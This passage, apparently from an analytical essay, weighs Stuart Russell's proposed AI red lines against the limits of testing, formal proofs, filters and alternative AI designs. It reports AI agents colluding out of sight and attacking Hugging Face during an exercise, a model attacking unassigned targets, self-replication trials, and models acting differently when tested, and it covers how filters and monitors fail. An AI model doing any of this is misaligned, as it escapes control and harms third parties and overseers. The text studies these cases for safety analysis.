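Russell objects that the looser versions of this standard would let companies carry on as before. A company that can pass by adding a watchdog and a dissent report has little reason to build AI that it understands, and when its next model outgrows the safeguards, it can add another watchdog. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, which is close to what Russell has said about language models since 2023. The company sees this as a reason to work towards better safety cases as it continues training, but Russell sees it as a reason not to release the models. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly wrote that companies should guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's computers, and that if this is hard to combine with good training, the company has to solve that problem.

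Yet Russell and his co-authors gave system-wide monitoring, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability as examples of safeguards in the 2025 article, and language model companies can supply all three. Guaranteed safe AI would also leave the neural network as poorly understood as before, since engineers would learn a great deal about modelling computer networks and checking proofs but perhaps nothing about why the model does what it does. Such safeguards should satisfy Russell for some red lines if his main purpose is to prevent breaches, but not if it is to end the training of giant black boxes.

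Skeptics of guaranteed safe AI object that the specification and the world model are the hard part. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can describe the world accurately enough to show that a system will obey a rule, then presumably nobody can ensure that it will.

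That answer works against anyone who claims certainty by some other route, but less well against someone who claims only a measured failure rate, since drug companies measure side effects without a model of every cell. Dalrymple and colleagues respond with the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same road conditions. The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The problem is worse for language models, because some users are trying to make them fail.

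The number of language models a graded standard would exclude depends mostly on the maximum risk it allows. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1 percent as an example, which is 100,000 times the yearly risk of one in 100 million that Russell would accept for losing control of a superintelligent system. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Clymer and colleagues want lower limits for worse disasters and their percentage applies to whatever period the regulator approves. But a regulator who asked every developer for a safety case could approve most of today's models under the first limit and could reject every system that its developers know only from tests under the second.

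## What testing and verification can show about a language model

Whether a developer could meet either limit depends on what she can establish about a network that nobody fully understands. She can run the network many times and count the violations, or she can analyze its parameters and try to prove something about every answer it could give. In the early 1990s, engineers who had to decide how far to trust the software in aircraft and nuclear plants worked out most of what testing can achieve.

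### How much risk Russell would accept

Russell bases his limit for AI risk on nuclear power. In the interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he started from an acceptable chance of a meltdown of one in ten million per year. He concluded that the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Mint also reports one in ten million for a meltdown, but Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports one in a million. Relative to the number of deaths, the extinction limit is less strict than the nuclear one. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill about a million times as many, yet by Russell's own figures the limit is only 10 to 100 times lower.

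In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Some company leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at around 10 percent, and dividing that by his limit of one in 100 million per year gives the lower figure. In the earlier interview he had said 100,000 to a million times, which is too low for the same inputs. The comparison is rough because the executives were guessing at a risk over many years, while Russell's limit is for one year. It shows how far the companies are from claiming the confidence he wants, but it doesn't measure the real danger.

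Stuart Russell would accept more risk of lesser harms and has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In his example, as Stellar Moments summarizes it, it might be acceptable for a system to impersonate a human once a month. He doesn't seem to have said whether he means once a month per user or across all users, and the evidence a developer needs depends heavily on the answer.

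### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers hold *n* separate conversations with a model and see no violation. If the model breaks the rule with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls below 5 percent when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean conversations, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the model breaks the rule in no more than 3 conversations per 1,000.

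A million clean conversations bring the limit down to 3 in a million. That sounds reassuring, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day could still produce up to 3,000 violations a day. The true number may be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. For a service of that size, stricter limits require much longer tests:

| Most violations the regulator allows | Highest rate per conversation | Clean test conversations required |
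|---|---|---|
| 3,000 a day | 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| One a day | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| One a month | 1 in 30 billion | 90 billion |
| One a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

To show that violations happen no more than once in a given period, the developer needs to test about three times as many conversations as the service handles in that period and find no violations. For one violation a year, that means three years of the service's entire traffic. If one violation turns up during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the testers need over 50% more conversations.

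By this arithmetic, Russell's lenient example is easy to satisfy if its limit applies to each user, but very hard if it applies to the whole service. Someone who has ten conversations a day has about 300 a month, so confirming a limit of one impersonation a month for each user takes about 900 clean trials. Confirming a limit of one a month for the whole service takes 90 billion.

A very large company could run a trillion test conversations for about a billion dollars, at a tenth of a cent each. But people couldn't read them all, so another program would have to decide which ones contained a violation. If that program always misses one kind of violation, a trillion clean results are no evidence that the model avoids it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast, cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests of ordinary software,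 so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that checks the results.

Some red-line violations are easier to recognize than others. An attempt to send a file to an outside computer leaves a record in the network's logs, but recognizing a false accusation against a real person requires checking the facts.

A clean test record proves little about future reliability. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. If a language model has come through a million test conversations without a failure, she should give it an even chance of coming through the next million. A service with a billion conversations a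 day would handle a million in about a minute and a half.

An observer who has good reasons, before testing, to expect a program to be reliable can be much more confident, but her conclusion then rests mainly on those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, she wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but she can test it for only a thousand. She has to more or less believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

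A developer can also repair each fault that testers find and keep testing. This helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often are found and fixed first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

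A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so strictly speaking the programmers should restart their count after each one. With ordinary software, they can often see which other parts depend on the line they changed. Training a language model to refuse one more request changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so it is harder to argue that earlier test results still apply.

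### Users who choose their questions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each test conversation is a random, independent draw from the conversations the model will have after release. Hostile users break that assumption. Suppose one prompt in 10^24 makes a model explain how to produce nerve gas. A trillion random test conversations would almost certainly miss it. After release, one determined person finds it by trial and error and posts it online, and 10,000 people paste it into the model the same day. The number of violations rises from none to 10,000 even though the model hasn't changed, because the violation rate depends on the users as well as the model.

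Testers could count attackers instead of conversations. If 1,000 skilled attackers all fail, probably no more than 0.3 percent of similar attackers would succeed. But if 100,000 similar attackers try after release, up to 300 could succeed, and the first to succeed could tell the others. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of even one success among those 100,000 is at most 5 percent, the developer would need to test about six million attackers and see them all fail. Even that number might be too low, because attackers learn from one another after release.

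Hostile testing can also make a model look worse than it is. Professional attackers produce violations that ordinary users would rarely see, so a developer who wants to know how often a chatbot defames people by accident should test it with ordinary questions.

A new setting can make a program less reliable even without an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. If a company tests a model as a homework tutor and then connects it to staff email, the environment changes a great deal, because the model will now read messages from strangers, some of which contain instructions.

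A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognizing tests, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, running more tests of the same kind won't correct that bias.

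### Ordinary software has the same problem

The same arithmetic applies outside AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers the requirement that a flight-control system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults along the way doesn't shorten the testing enough. For a program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli projected that the last fault needing repair would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

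Installing several components that do the same job helps only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli doubted that separate versions of a program do. In the best-known experiment on software, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than chance would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to as well. They still think that separate versions are better than one, though by much less than if they failed independently. The same doubt applies to language models that check one another, especially when they learned from much the same text.

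Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system has to respond only once a day, a little over a year of testing is enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. At one response a month, 16 days are enough. A language model that a plant operator consulted once a month, with a fixed list of possible questions, might pass a very strict test. The exception doesn't apply to a public chatbot, which responds thousands of times a second across all its users.

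They saw only two options for aircraft, and found neither "very appealing". Regulators could lower the requirement to something testable or give up measuring. Aviation regulators chose the second. The American authority's limit on catastrophic failures in airliners, less than one in a billion per hour, excluded software faults. The certification guidelines set no number for software, on the grounds that no available method of estimating software errors was trustworthy enough, and told manufacturers to follow good practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by testing.

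In Russell's fable, the regulator tells the bird breeders to come back when they can prove a very high probability of safety. But real regulators have let passengers fly for decades even though nobody could state such a probability for the aircraft's software. Aviation has not always quantified its software risks before release, which weakens Russell's analogy between language models and aircraft.

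Russell's account of engines has a similar problem. According to Stellar Moments, he said that an aircraft engine must run continuously for 80,000 hours without failure before it is certified. That would take nine years, but the standard American endurance test for certification lasts 150 hours. Even 80,000 hours without failure would show only that the engine fails less often than about once every 27,000 hours. Manufacturers can justify much stronger claims because they know how metal wears and cracks, and can test each part under more stress than it will meet in flight.

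This explanation supports Russell's argument, because it means that an engine is trustworthy when people understand it, not when it has been tested for long enough. Something similar is true of aircraft software. Its makers write down what the software must do, connect each piece of code to one of those requirements and review it. A regulator who accepts this instead of a failure rate can examine the makers' work. No developer can connect a language model's parameters to requirements in this way, so a regulator who followed aviation's actual practice would have little to review.

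But this practice sometimes gets too much credit. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that the guidelines required a very low probability of failure but accepted an inadequate substitute for evidence of it. They calculated that if a method of building software has produced ten successful products out of ten, someone with no other information should put the chance that the eleventh will succeed at 11 in 12. A company that has released ten models without a serious breach can claim roughly the same chance that its next model will avoid one. In 2011 they complained that engineers still hadn't collected evidence on how often such practices work. They also attributed the problem to complexity rather than to software itself, so any AI as complicated as a language model would have it too.

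Nuclear regulators took a different approach that fits Russell's proposal better. British guidance from the early 1990s said not to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A regulator could likewise limit the reliability it assumes for a language model and require the developer to put a simpler safety mechanism between the model and the harm.

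Engineers can also claim that a simple barrier has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and careful design are evidence of this, and that engineers shouldn't confuse it with evidence for a particular failure rate. The difference matters in heavy use, where a model that tries to copy itself once in a million conversations is bound to try eventually. But if engineers are 99 percent sure that the short program blocking its way has no flaw, the chance that a copy ever gets past that program is at most 1 percent, even after a billion attempts. A regulator might accept 1 percent for some harms. For a risk of extinction, Russell's limit would require engineers to be more than 99.999999 percent sure. Nobody can be that sure of a complicated argument, because the proof might contain a mistake or rest on a wrong description of the computer.

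### Proofs about neural networks

The other way for a developer to get past the limits of testing is to prove something about the network itself. Australian researchers produced a proof of this kind for conventional software in 2009, showing that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification says. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the researchers designed it with the proof in mind. Johnson and Butler had argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it. Engineers don't design a language model's parameters, because training sets them.

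Researchers can nevertheless prove some things about how small neural networks behave. The first impressive result was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and about 13,000 parameters. *Reluplex* proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that there is no conflict. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed that fits this description.

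That is a behavioral red line, proved for a trained network whose parameters mean nothing to a human reader. It refutes the broadest version of the claim that black boxes can't comply. But the proof was hard to find, even though each network has only 300 simple units, which either pass their input on or output zero. In principle the units can be on or off in about 10^90 combinations, and the tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so with every known method the work can grow explosively with network size in the worst case.

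Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrower. They show that the network will still recognize one particular photograph, say of a stop sign, if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Each new photograph needs its own proof. In 2019, Jia and colleagues obtained comparable guarantees for text. They trained small networks to judge whether a film review was favorable, and proved for many reviews that no permitted combination of synonyms would change the network's judgment.

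A red line for a language model would be harder to prove than these results, partly because of the model's size. A network with ten trillion parameters, the figure Russell uses, is several hundred million times larger than the ones that advise pilots. The rule is also harder to define. "Straight ahead and approaching" is a condition on five numbers, whereas no one has a formula that separates prompts and answers about nerve gas from the rest of chemistry. Faster tools may help with the size but would not provide that formula. No developer appears to have proved such a red line for a language model on sale.

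In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a way around the problem of size. They trained tiny transformers, the type of network that language models use, to pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can check them all. Checking every list is a proof, but a very long one, and the same check on a real language model would take too long to finish. The researchers wanted shorter proofs based on how the network works.

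"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports the results of applying 102 proof strategies to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and strategies that described the mechanism more accurately proved a higher minimum accuracy. These results support Russell's view that guarantees come from understanding, and show that an engineer can sometimes gain that understanding after training by analyzing the finished network.

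The method had problems even at this size. A description of the network captures most of what each part does and leaves a remainder with no apparent pattern. The researchers had to assume the worst case for each remainder in their proof. The resulting errors grow as they pass from one part to the next, and a language model has vastly more parts. The researchers also proved only a minimum accuracy averaged over all lists. If someone proved that a chatbot obeyed a red line on 99 percent of possible prompts, hostile users would look for the other 1 percent.

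Interpretability research on large models aims for less than proof. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how one of the company's smaller commercial models arrived at particular answers. They found, for example, that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. They estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of what the model did.

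Interpretability research is better at finding a dangerous mechanism than at showing that none exists. A researcher who finds the part of a network that produces deceptive answers has learned something definite, but if she finds nothing, the part may not exist or her tools may have missed it. Littlewood and Strigini's observer needed strong, well-founded reasons to expect reliability before her test began. More testing can't provide those reasons, but a partial understanding of the network might one day provide some. Nobody can yet say how much more confidence a regulator should have in a model's test result when researchers have also looked inside the model and found nothing alarming.

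### What a filter can catch

A developer who can prove little about a model might still try to catch every bad answer before it reaches the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical results on how far filtering can work. It begins with filters that inspect a user's prompt before it reaches the model. Such a filter normally has to run much faster than the model, because otherwise a company could use the filter's intelligence instead of the model's.

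Researchers have shown that a language model can exist for which no filter works if the filter has less computing time than the model. Cryptography can lock a message so that reading it takes a certain amount of computing. The model has time to unlock a harmful request but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the harmful prompt from an innocent one. The result depends on widely held assumptions in cryptography. It also concerns a model built for the purpose, whose behavior the researchers call contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later, and cite a flaw in the Ethereum network that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

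Their result on filters that inspect answers is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. They show that for any language model, there could be another model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no practical filter can distinguish them from the first model's. They point out that this matters only where harm is hard to recognize. Where a program can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, a filter is simple to build.

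That condition again makes a ban on copying easier to enforce than a ban on weapons advice, which may look like ordinary chemistry. Russell has suggested requiring a permanent detector for violations, with an off switch, as a backup to the developer's proof. Such a detector would help catch copying but would miss much of the weapons advice.

The theorem on prompts also applies only to filters that let innocent prompts through. It doesn't cover a barrier that refuses everything except a short list of approved actions, because such a barrier doesn't have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in general. That kind of barrier makes the system less useful, however. Ball and colleagues conclude that no one can make a model safe using only external filters, and that a regulator would need access to the model's workings. Their conclusion supports Russell's view that filters aren't enough, at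 least for an assistant that will answer any question, but it doesn't show that access to the workings would be enough.

### Named red lines and the 2026 record

Recent tests have produced red-line violations often enough that nobody needed a trillion trials to find them. Butler and Finelli noted that experiments can refute a claim of very high reliability but can't confirm one. The same holds for the claim that a model never crosses a red line, which a single violation disproves.

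The oldest evidence is on copying. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two openly published language models to make a running copy of themselves on the same computer. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused. If the red line forbids only unauthorized copying, the title overstates the result, because the researchers told the models to do it. But the trials undermine the argument that language models are unable to copy themselves, at least when the files are accessible and unguarded. They also show that these two models had no trained reluctance to do so.

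The clearest breach of a proposed red line is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a hacking exercise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise would be scored.

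The attack happened during a hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would break into a computer. It does show that agents can fail together. Treating the 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate trials would have badly misjudged the risk, because the agents influenced one another and hundreds failed together. Companies increasingly sell agents that work in groups, and a long clean record for single agents may not apply to those groups.

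Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. The tests took place in a fully simulated environment, after OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked such targets by tampering with software that others would install, although nobody had asked it to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent.

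The filters were off, so these figures describe the model, not the product OpenAI sells. The model would fail Russell's own rule, which forbids attempts. A regulator applying the 2025 article's looser wording would also have to ask how often the complete product, with filters on, breaks into anything. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, more than three weeks before the institute reported its results.

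OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it exceeded its authority in internal tests. Testing worked here because a model that often exceeds its authority will do so during testing. Testing will work less well as models improve. If a later model attacked nothing in 1,000 simulated runs, OpenAI could claim with 95 percent confidence that it attacks in fewer than 0.3 percent of such runs. A company that deployed a million agents a day under similar conditions could still expect up to 3,000 attacks daily.

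OpenAI could narrow the gap by running more tests, but each test puts an agent with hacking skills behind a barrier that might fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, and there were only about 700 of them.

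## Whether AI built from understood components could take their place

If a law kept language models off the market, narrow programs such as X-ray readers could stay on sale. The public would lose general-purpose assistants until somebody built a different kind that could meet the law's requirements.

In *Written Testimony*, Russell named four lines of research that might lead to such a system: systems that learn what people want, formal oracles, well-founded AI, and formal verification of software in general. He wrote that assistance games, his own group's main approach, were far too immature for a regulator to require.

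### Well-founded AI

Russell's 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, describe well-founded AI as a system made of components with a rigorous meaning, so that engineers can work out how the whole will behave from the parts and how they fit together. A component has a rigorous meaning if a mathematical rule gives its output, or the probability of each possible output, for every input. Addition and an instruction to toss a coin that lands heads one time in five are both examples.

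A language model would meet that definition, because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions combined by simple rules. But no one can point to a parameter that stands for, say, the share of smokers who have bronchitis. The definition therefore also needs to require parts that engineers can match to things in the world, which is harder to write into a law.

Russell's usual example of a suitable technology is probabilistic programming, which Staton (2025) describes in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* as writing statistical models as programs. The programmer writes down how the data could have come about, including any random steps, and a general-purpose algorithm infers the likely causes from the data.

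Russell's slides include a program of a few lines for finding people who run many fake accounts on a website. Given a record of transactions and recommendations, it estimates which accounts share an owner. It assumes that about 95 percent of people are honest and have one account each, that a dishonest person typically has around a hundred, and that two accounts with the same owner recommend each other 99 percent of the time after a transaction. An official could challenge any of these assumptions, just as a nuclear regulator can ask who made the cooling tubes.

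### A proof about a patient database

A smaller program shows what engineers can prove. Suppose a clinic's database records whether each patient smokes, has a cough and has HIV, and that HIV status is private. A nurse wants to know how likely it is that a patient has bronchitis. With invented figures, the program might be:

```
bronchitis = chance(0.20 if record.smoker else 0.05)
cough      = chance(0.80 if bronchitis else 0.10)
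observe(cough == record.cough)
return probability(bronchitis)
```

Of 100 smokers, 20 have bronchitis, and 16 of those cough. Of the 80 without it, 8 cough. So 16 of the 24 smokers who cough have bronchitis, and the program returns 67 percent. For a non-smoker with a cough, it returns 30 percent.

To prove that HIV status never affects the answer, a checker labels each field in the record public or private and reads the program line by line. It labels a value private if the program computes it from a private value or sets it in a way that depends on one, and it rejects the program if the returned value is private. Here every line uses only public values, so the program passes.

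Passing the check proves that a program's answers don't depend on HIV status. If two records differ only in HIV status, the first line gives bronchitis the same chance for both, the second does the same for the cough, and so on to the end, so each possible answer is equally likely for both. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) explains that labeling rules of this kind can guarantee it for every program that follows them. Researchers need to prove the rules correct only once, and a computer can then check each new program very quickly.

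A program can leak a private value without copying it, which *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) calls implicit flow. Suppose a programmer knows that HIV makes other causes of coughing more common, and raises their probability from 0.10 to 0.30 for patients who have it. The program's answer for a smoker with a cough and HIV then falls from 67 percent to 40 percent. Anyone who knows the program can infer the patient's HIV status from the answer. The checker rejects this program, even though it would be more accurate than one that ignored HIV.

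Such a simple checker also rejects some harmless programs. *Predicate Pairing for Program Verification* (2017) describes one that adds a number computed from private data to a public total, then subtracts the same number, computed a different way. Nothing leaks, but the labeling rules would reject the program, and verifying it took a stronger tool. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, and the method avoids this limit by sometimes rejecting harmless ones.

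The proof also doesn't stop people from inferring private information from what is public. If the public part of a patient's record lists medicines, any HIV drugs on the list reveal the patient's HIV status. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) connects noninterference with the diagrams statisticians use to trace which variables influence others, but leaves the extension to probability for later.

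### When the inputs are free text

The proof works because HIV status has its own field. But a doctor's note might read, "Cough for three weeks. Tolerating HIV drugs well." The program needs the first sentence and must ignore the second. If the clinic labels the whole note private, the checker will reject any program whose answer depends on it. If the clinic labels it public, the checker will pass programs that reveal the patient's HIV status, and the proof will still be valid.

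The clinic could add a component that reads the note and reports only whether the patient coughs. For ordinary prose, the only good way to build such a reader is to train a neural network, which would itself be a black box. Limiting its output to a single yes or no doesn't rule out a leak, because HIV status is also a yes or no, and a faulty reader could report that instead.

Free text in the question causes much less trouble. A language model could turn the nurse's typed question into a short program without seeing any records, and the checker could examine the program before it runs. The model might misinterpret the question and write a program that answers a different one, but no program that passed the check could reveal the private field.

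*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. A language model gathers relevant background knowledge and writes a small probabilistic program for each question, and the program does the reasoning. The researchers offer it as a proof of concept and compare its answers with human judgments. An official could read each program, but many of the assumptions in it would come from the language model.

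Probabilistic programs do best where engineers can list the relevant facts. ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) claims that since 2019 MIT's tools have outperformed machine learning in several applications, using about a twentieth of the code experts would write by hand. It calls the approach "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". These are the project's own claims, and it does not compare its tools with language models on general tasks such as writing, tutoring or answering everyday questions.

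Russell's own project on well-founded AI has a similar aim. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes it as an "alternative bet to modern deep learning" that combines probabilistic programming with formal verification. Of the five papers listed as its results, only one has probabilistic programs in its title, and another is about a neural network that plays chess. POPL's *A Programming Languages Take on Principled Foundations for AI* (2026) indicates that Basis, a research organization that also builds on probabilistic programming, still described its work as ongoing research in January 2026. Nobody appears to have built a well-founded system that a ChatGPT user would accept as a replacement.

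### Formal oracles

A formal oracle keeps a list of statements, starting with premises that people supply. The AI's only job is to pick a rule of inference and some statements already on the list. A small conventional program then applies the rule and adds the conclusion. Suppose the premises are that every patient on a ward is vaccinated or isolated, that Ms. Lee is a patient on the ward, and that she is not vaccinated. One step adds "Ms. Lee is vaccinated or isolated", and another adds "Ms. Lee is isolated". No step leads to "Ms. Lee is vaccinated".

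Every rule guarantees a true conclusion when the statements it uses are true. So if the premises are true, every conclusion added to the list must also be true, however long the list grows. A hostile AI could waste years on pointless conclusions, but it could never add one that doesn't follow.

False premises can still produce false conclusions. Contradictory premises are worse, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the ward's records also list Ms. Lee as vaccinated, the oracle can validly conclude anything about her.

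Russell overstated when he told the senators that formal oracles "cannot deceive or give incorrect answers", because someone can deceive with true statements. An oracle might report that a drug relieves pain in 60 percent of patients without ever deriving that it damages the liver in 5 percent. Its operators can largely prevent this by fixing the question in advance and accepting only a proof, a disproof or no answer.

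Formal oracles have done best in mathematics, where people can write down all the premises. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every inference. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system needed up to three days for some of them. Most chatbot requests, such as help with a cover letter or a dispute with a landlord, have no such translation because nobody has written down their premises.

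AlphaProof also contains a language model, which it combines with the search method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. So the most impressive formal oracle so far relies on the technology that Russell hopes oracles could replace.

### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who share a score. The score depends on what the person wants, which the machine doesn't know at first and has to infer from her actions. Russell expects a machine that plays well to ask permission, leave alone whatever it is unsure about, and let people switch it off.

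Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of that last claim in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose an assistant is considering cancelling its user's afternoon meetings, and it sees a 60 percent chance that she would value this at +10 and a 40 percent chance of −10. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and she stops it whenever the plan is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The assistant does best by asking, so it has no reason to disable its off switch. More generally, they proved that asking is never worse when the person decides rationally, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

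The result weakens if the user makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the assistant does better by acting on its own once she is wrong more than four times in ten. If it is 95 percent sure that she wants the meetings cancelled, it should stop asking once she is wrong more than one time in 20. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning gives an overconfident machine a reason to ignore a competent adult.

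The machine may also have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. Only the user can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see which version the code suits. Running the code is worth +3 if both are version 1.0 and +5 if both are version 2.0. Running old code on the new system is worth −1, and running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. The four combinations are equally likely.

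If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even a perfectly helpful machine with a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, also found that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. The problem disappears if the machine can tell her everything it knows, but that becomes less realistic as machines come to know far more than their users.

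Working out the best way to play is also hard. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call exact solutions intractable in general. They identify a class of games that a machine can solve after a single round and demonstrate this on a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal play in repeated games.

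In the most ambitious test so far, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard learning method produced an assistant that barely helped, because its early guesses were usually wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the player's next action, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

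In 1,000 games with a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, a method similar to an early stage of chatbot training, built about 3 percent and saved four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke a misplaced block, AssistanceZero sometimes removed similar blocks without being told. The researchers did not compare it with full chatbot training, which they thought would be hard to apply to the game.

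AssistanceZero is also a neural network, so it is still a black box, though a better-motivated one. Nobody has proved that it plays well enough to have the properties the theory predicts. Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, suggest using assistance games to train language models, with one model simulating the user and another judging whether the task succeeded. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that must decide when to ask a user what she means, and uses a language model to simulate the user. As of 2026, assistance games look more like a way to improve language models than a replacement for them.

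### Software that carries its own proof

Russell's proposal for computers that run only software proven safe relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. The computer's owner sets a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own memory and never open a network connection. The computer derives a logical formula from each incoming program that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The programmer supplies a proof of that formula, and the computer checks it before running the program. If someone tampers with the program so that it could break the policy, the proof will fail the check, so the owner doesn't have to trust the programmer or a licensing authority.

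Russell told the senators that switching to computers that run only software they have verified as safe would be a huge undertaking, and acknowledged that proof-carrying code was not yet widely used. No major chipmaker is known to require such proofs. Linux, the operating system on most servers, does something similar on a small scale. It runs certain small programs in its core only after an automatic checker confirms that they will finish and stay within their memory. Attackers have sometimes taken control of computers through mistakes in that checker, so a chip that enforced the law would need a checker that was itself proven correct.

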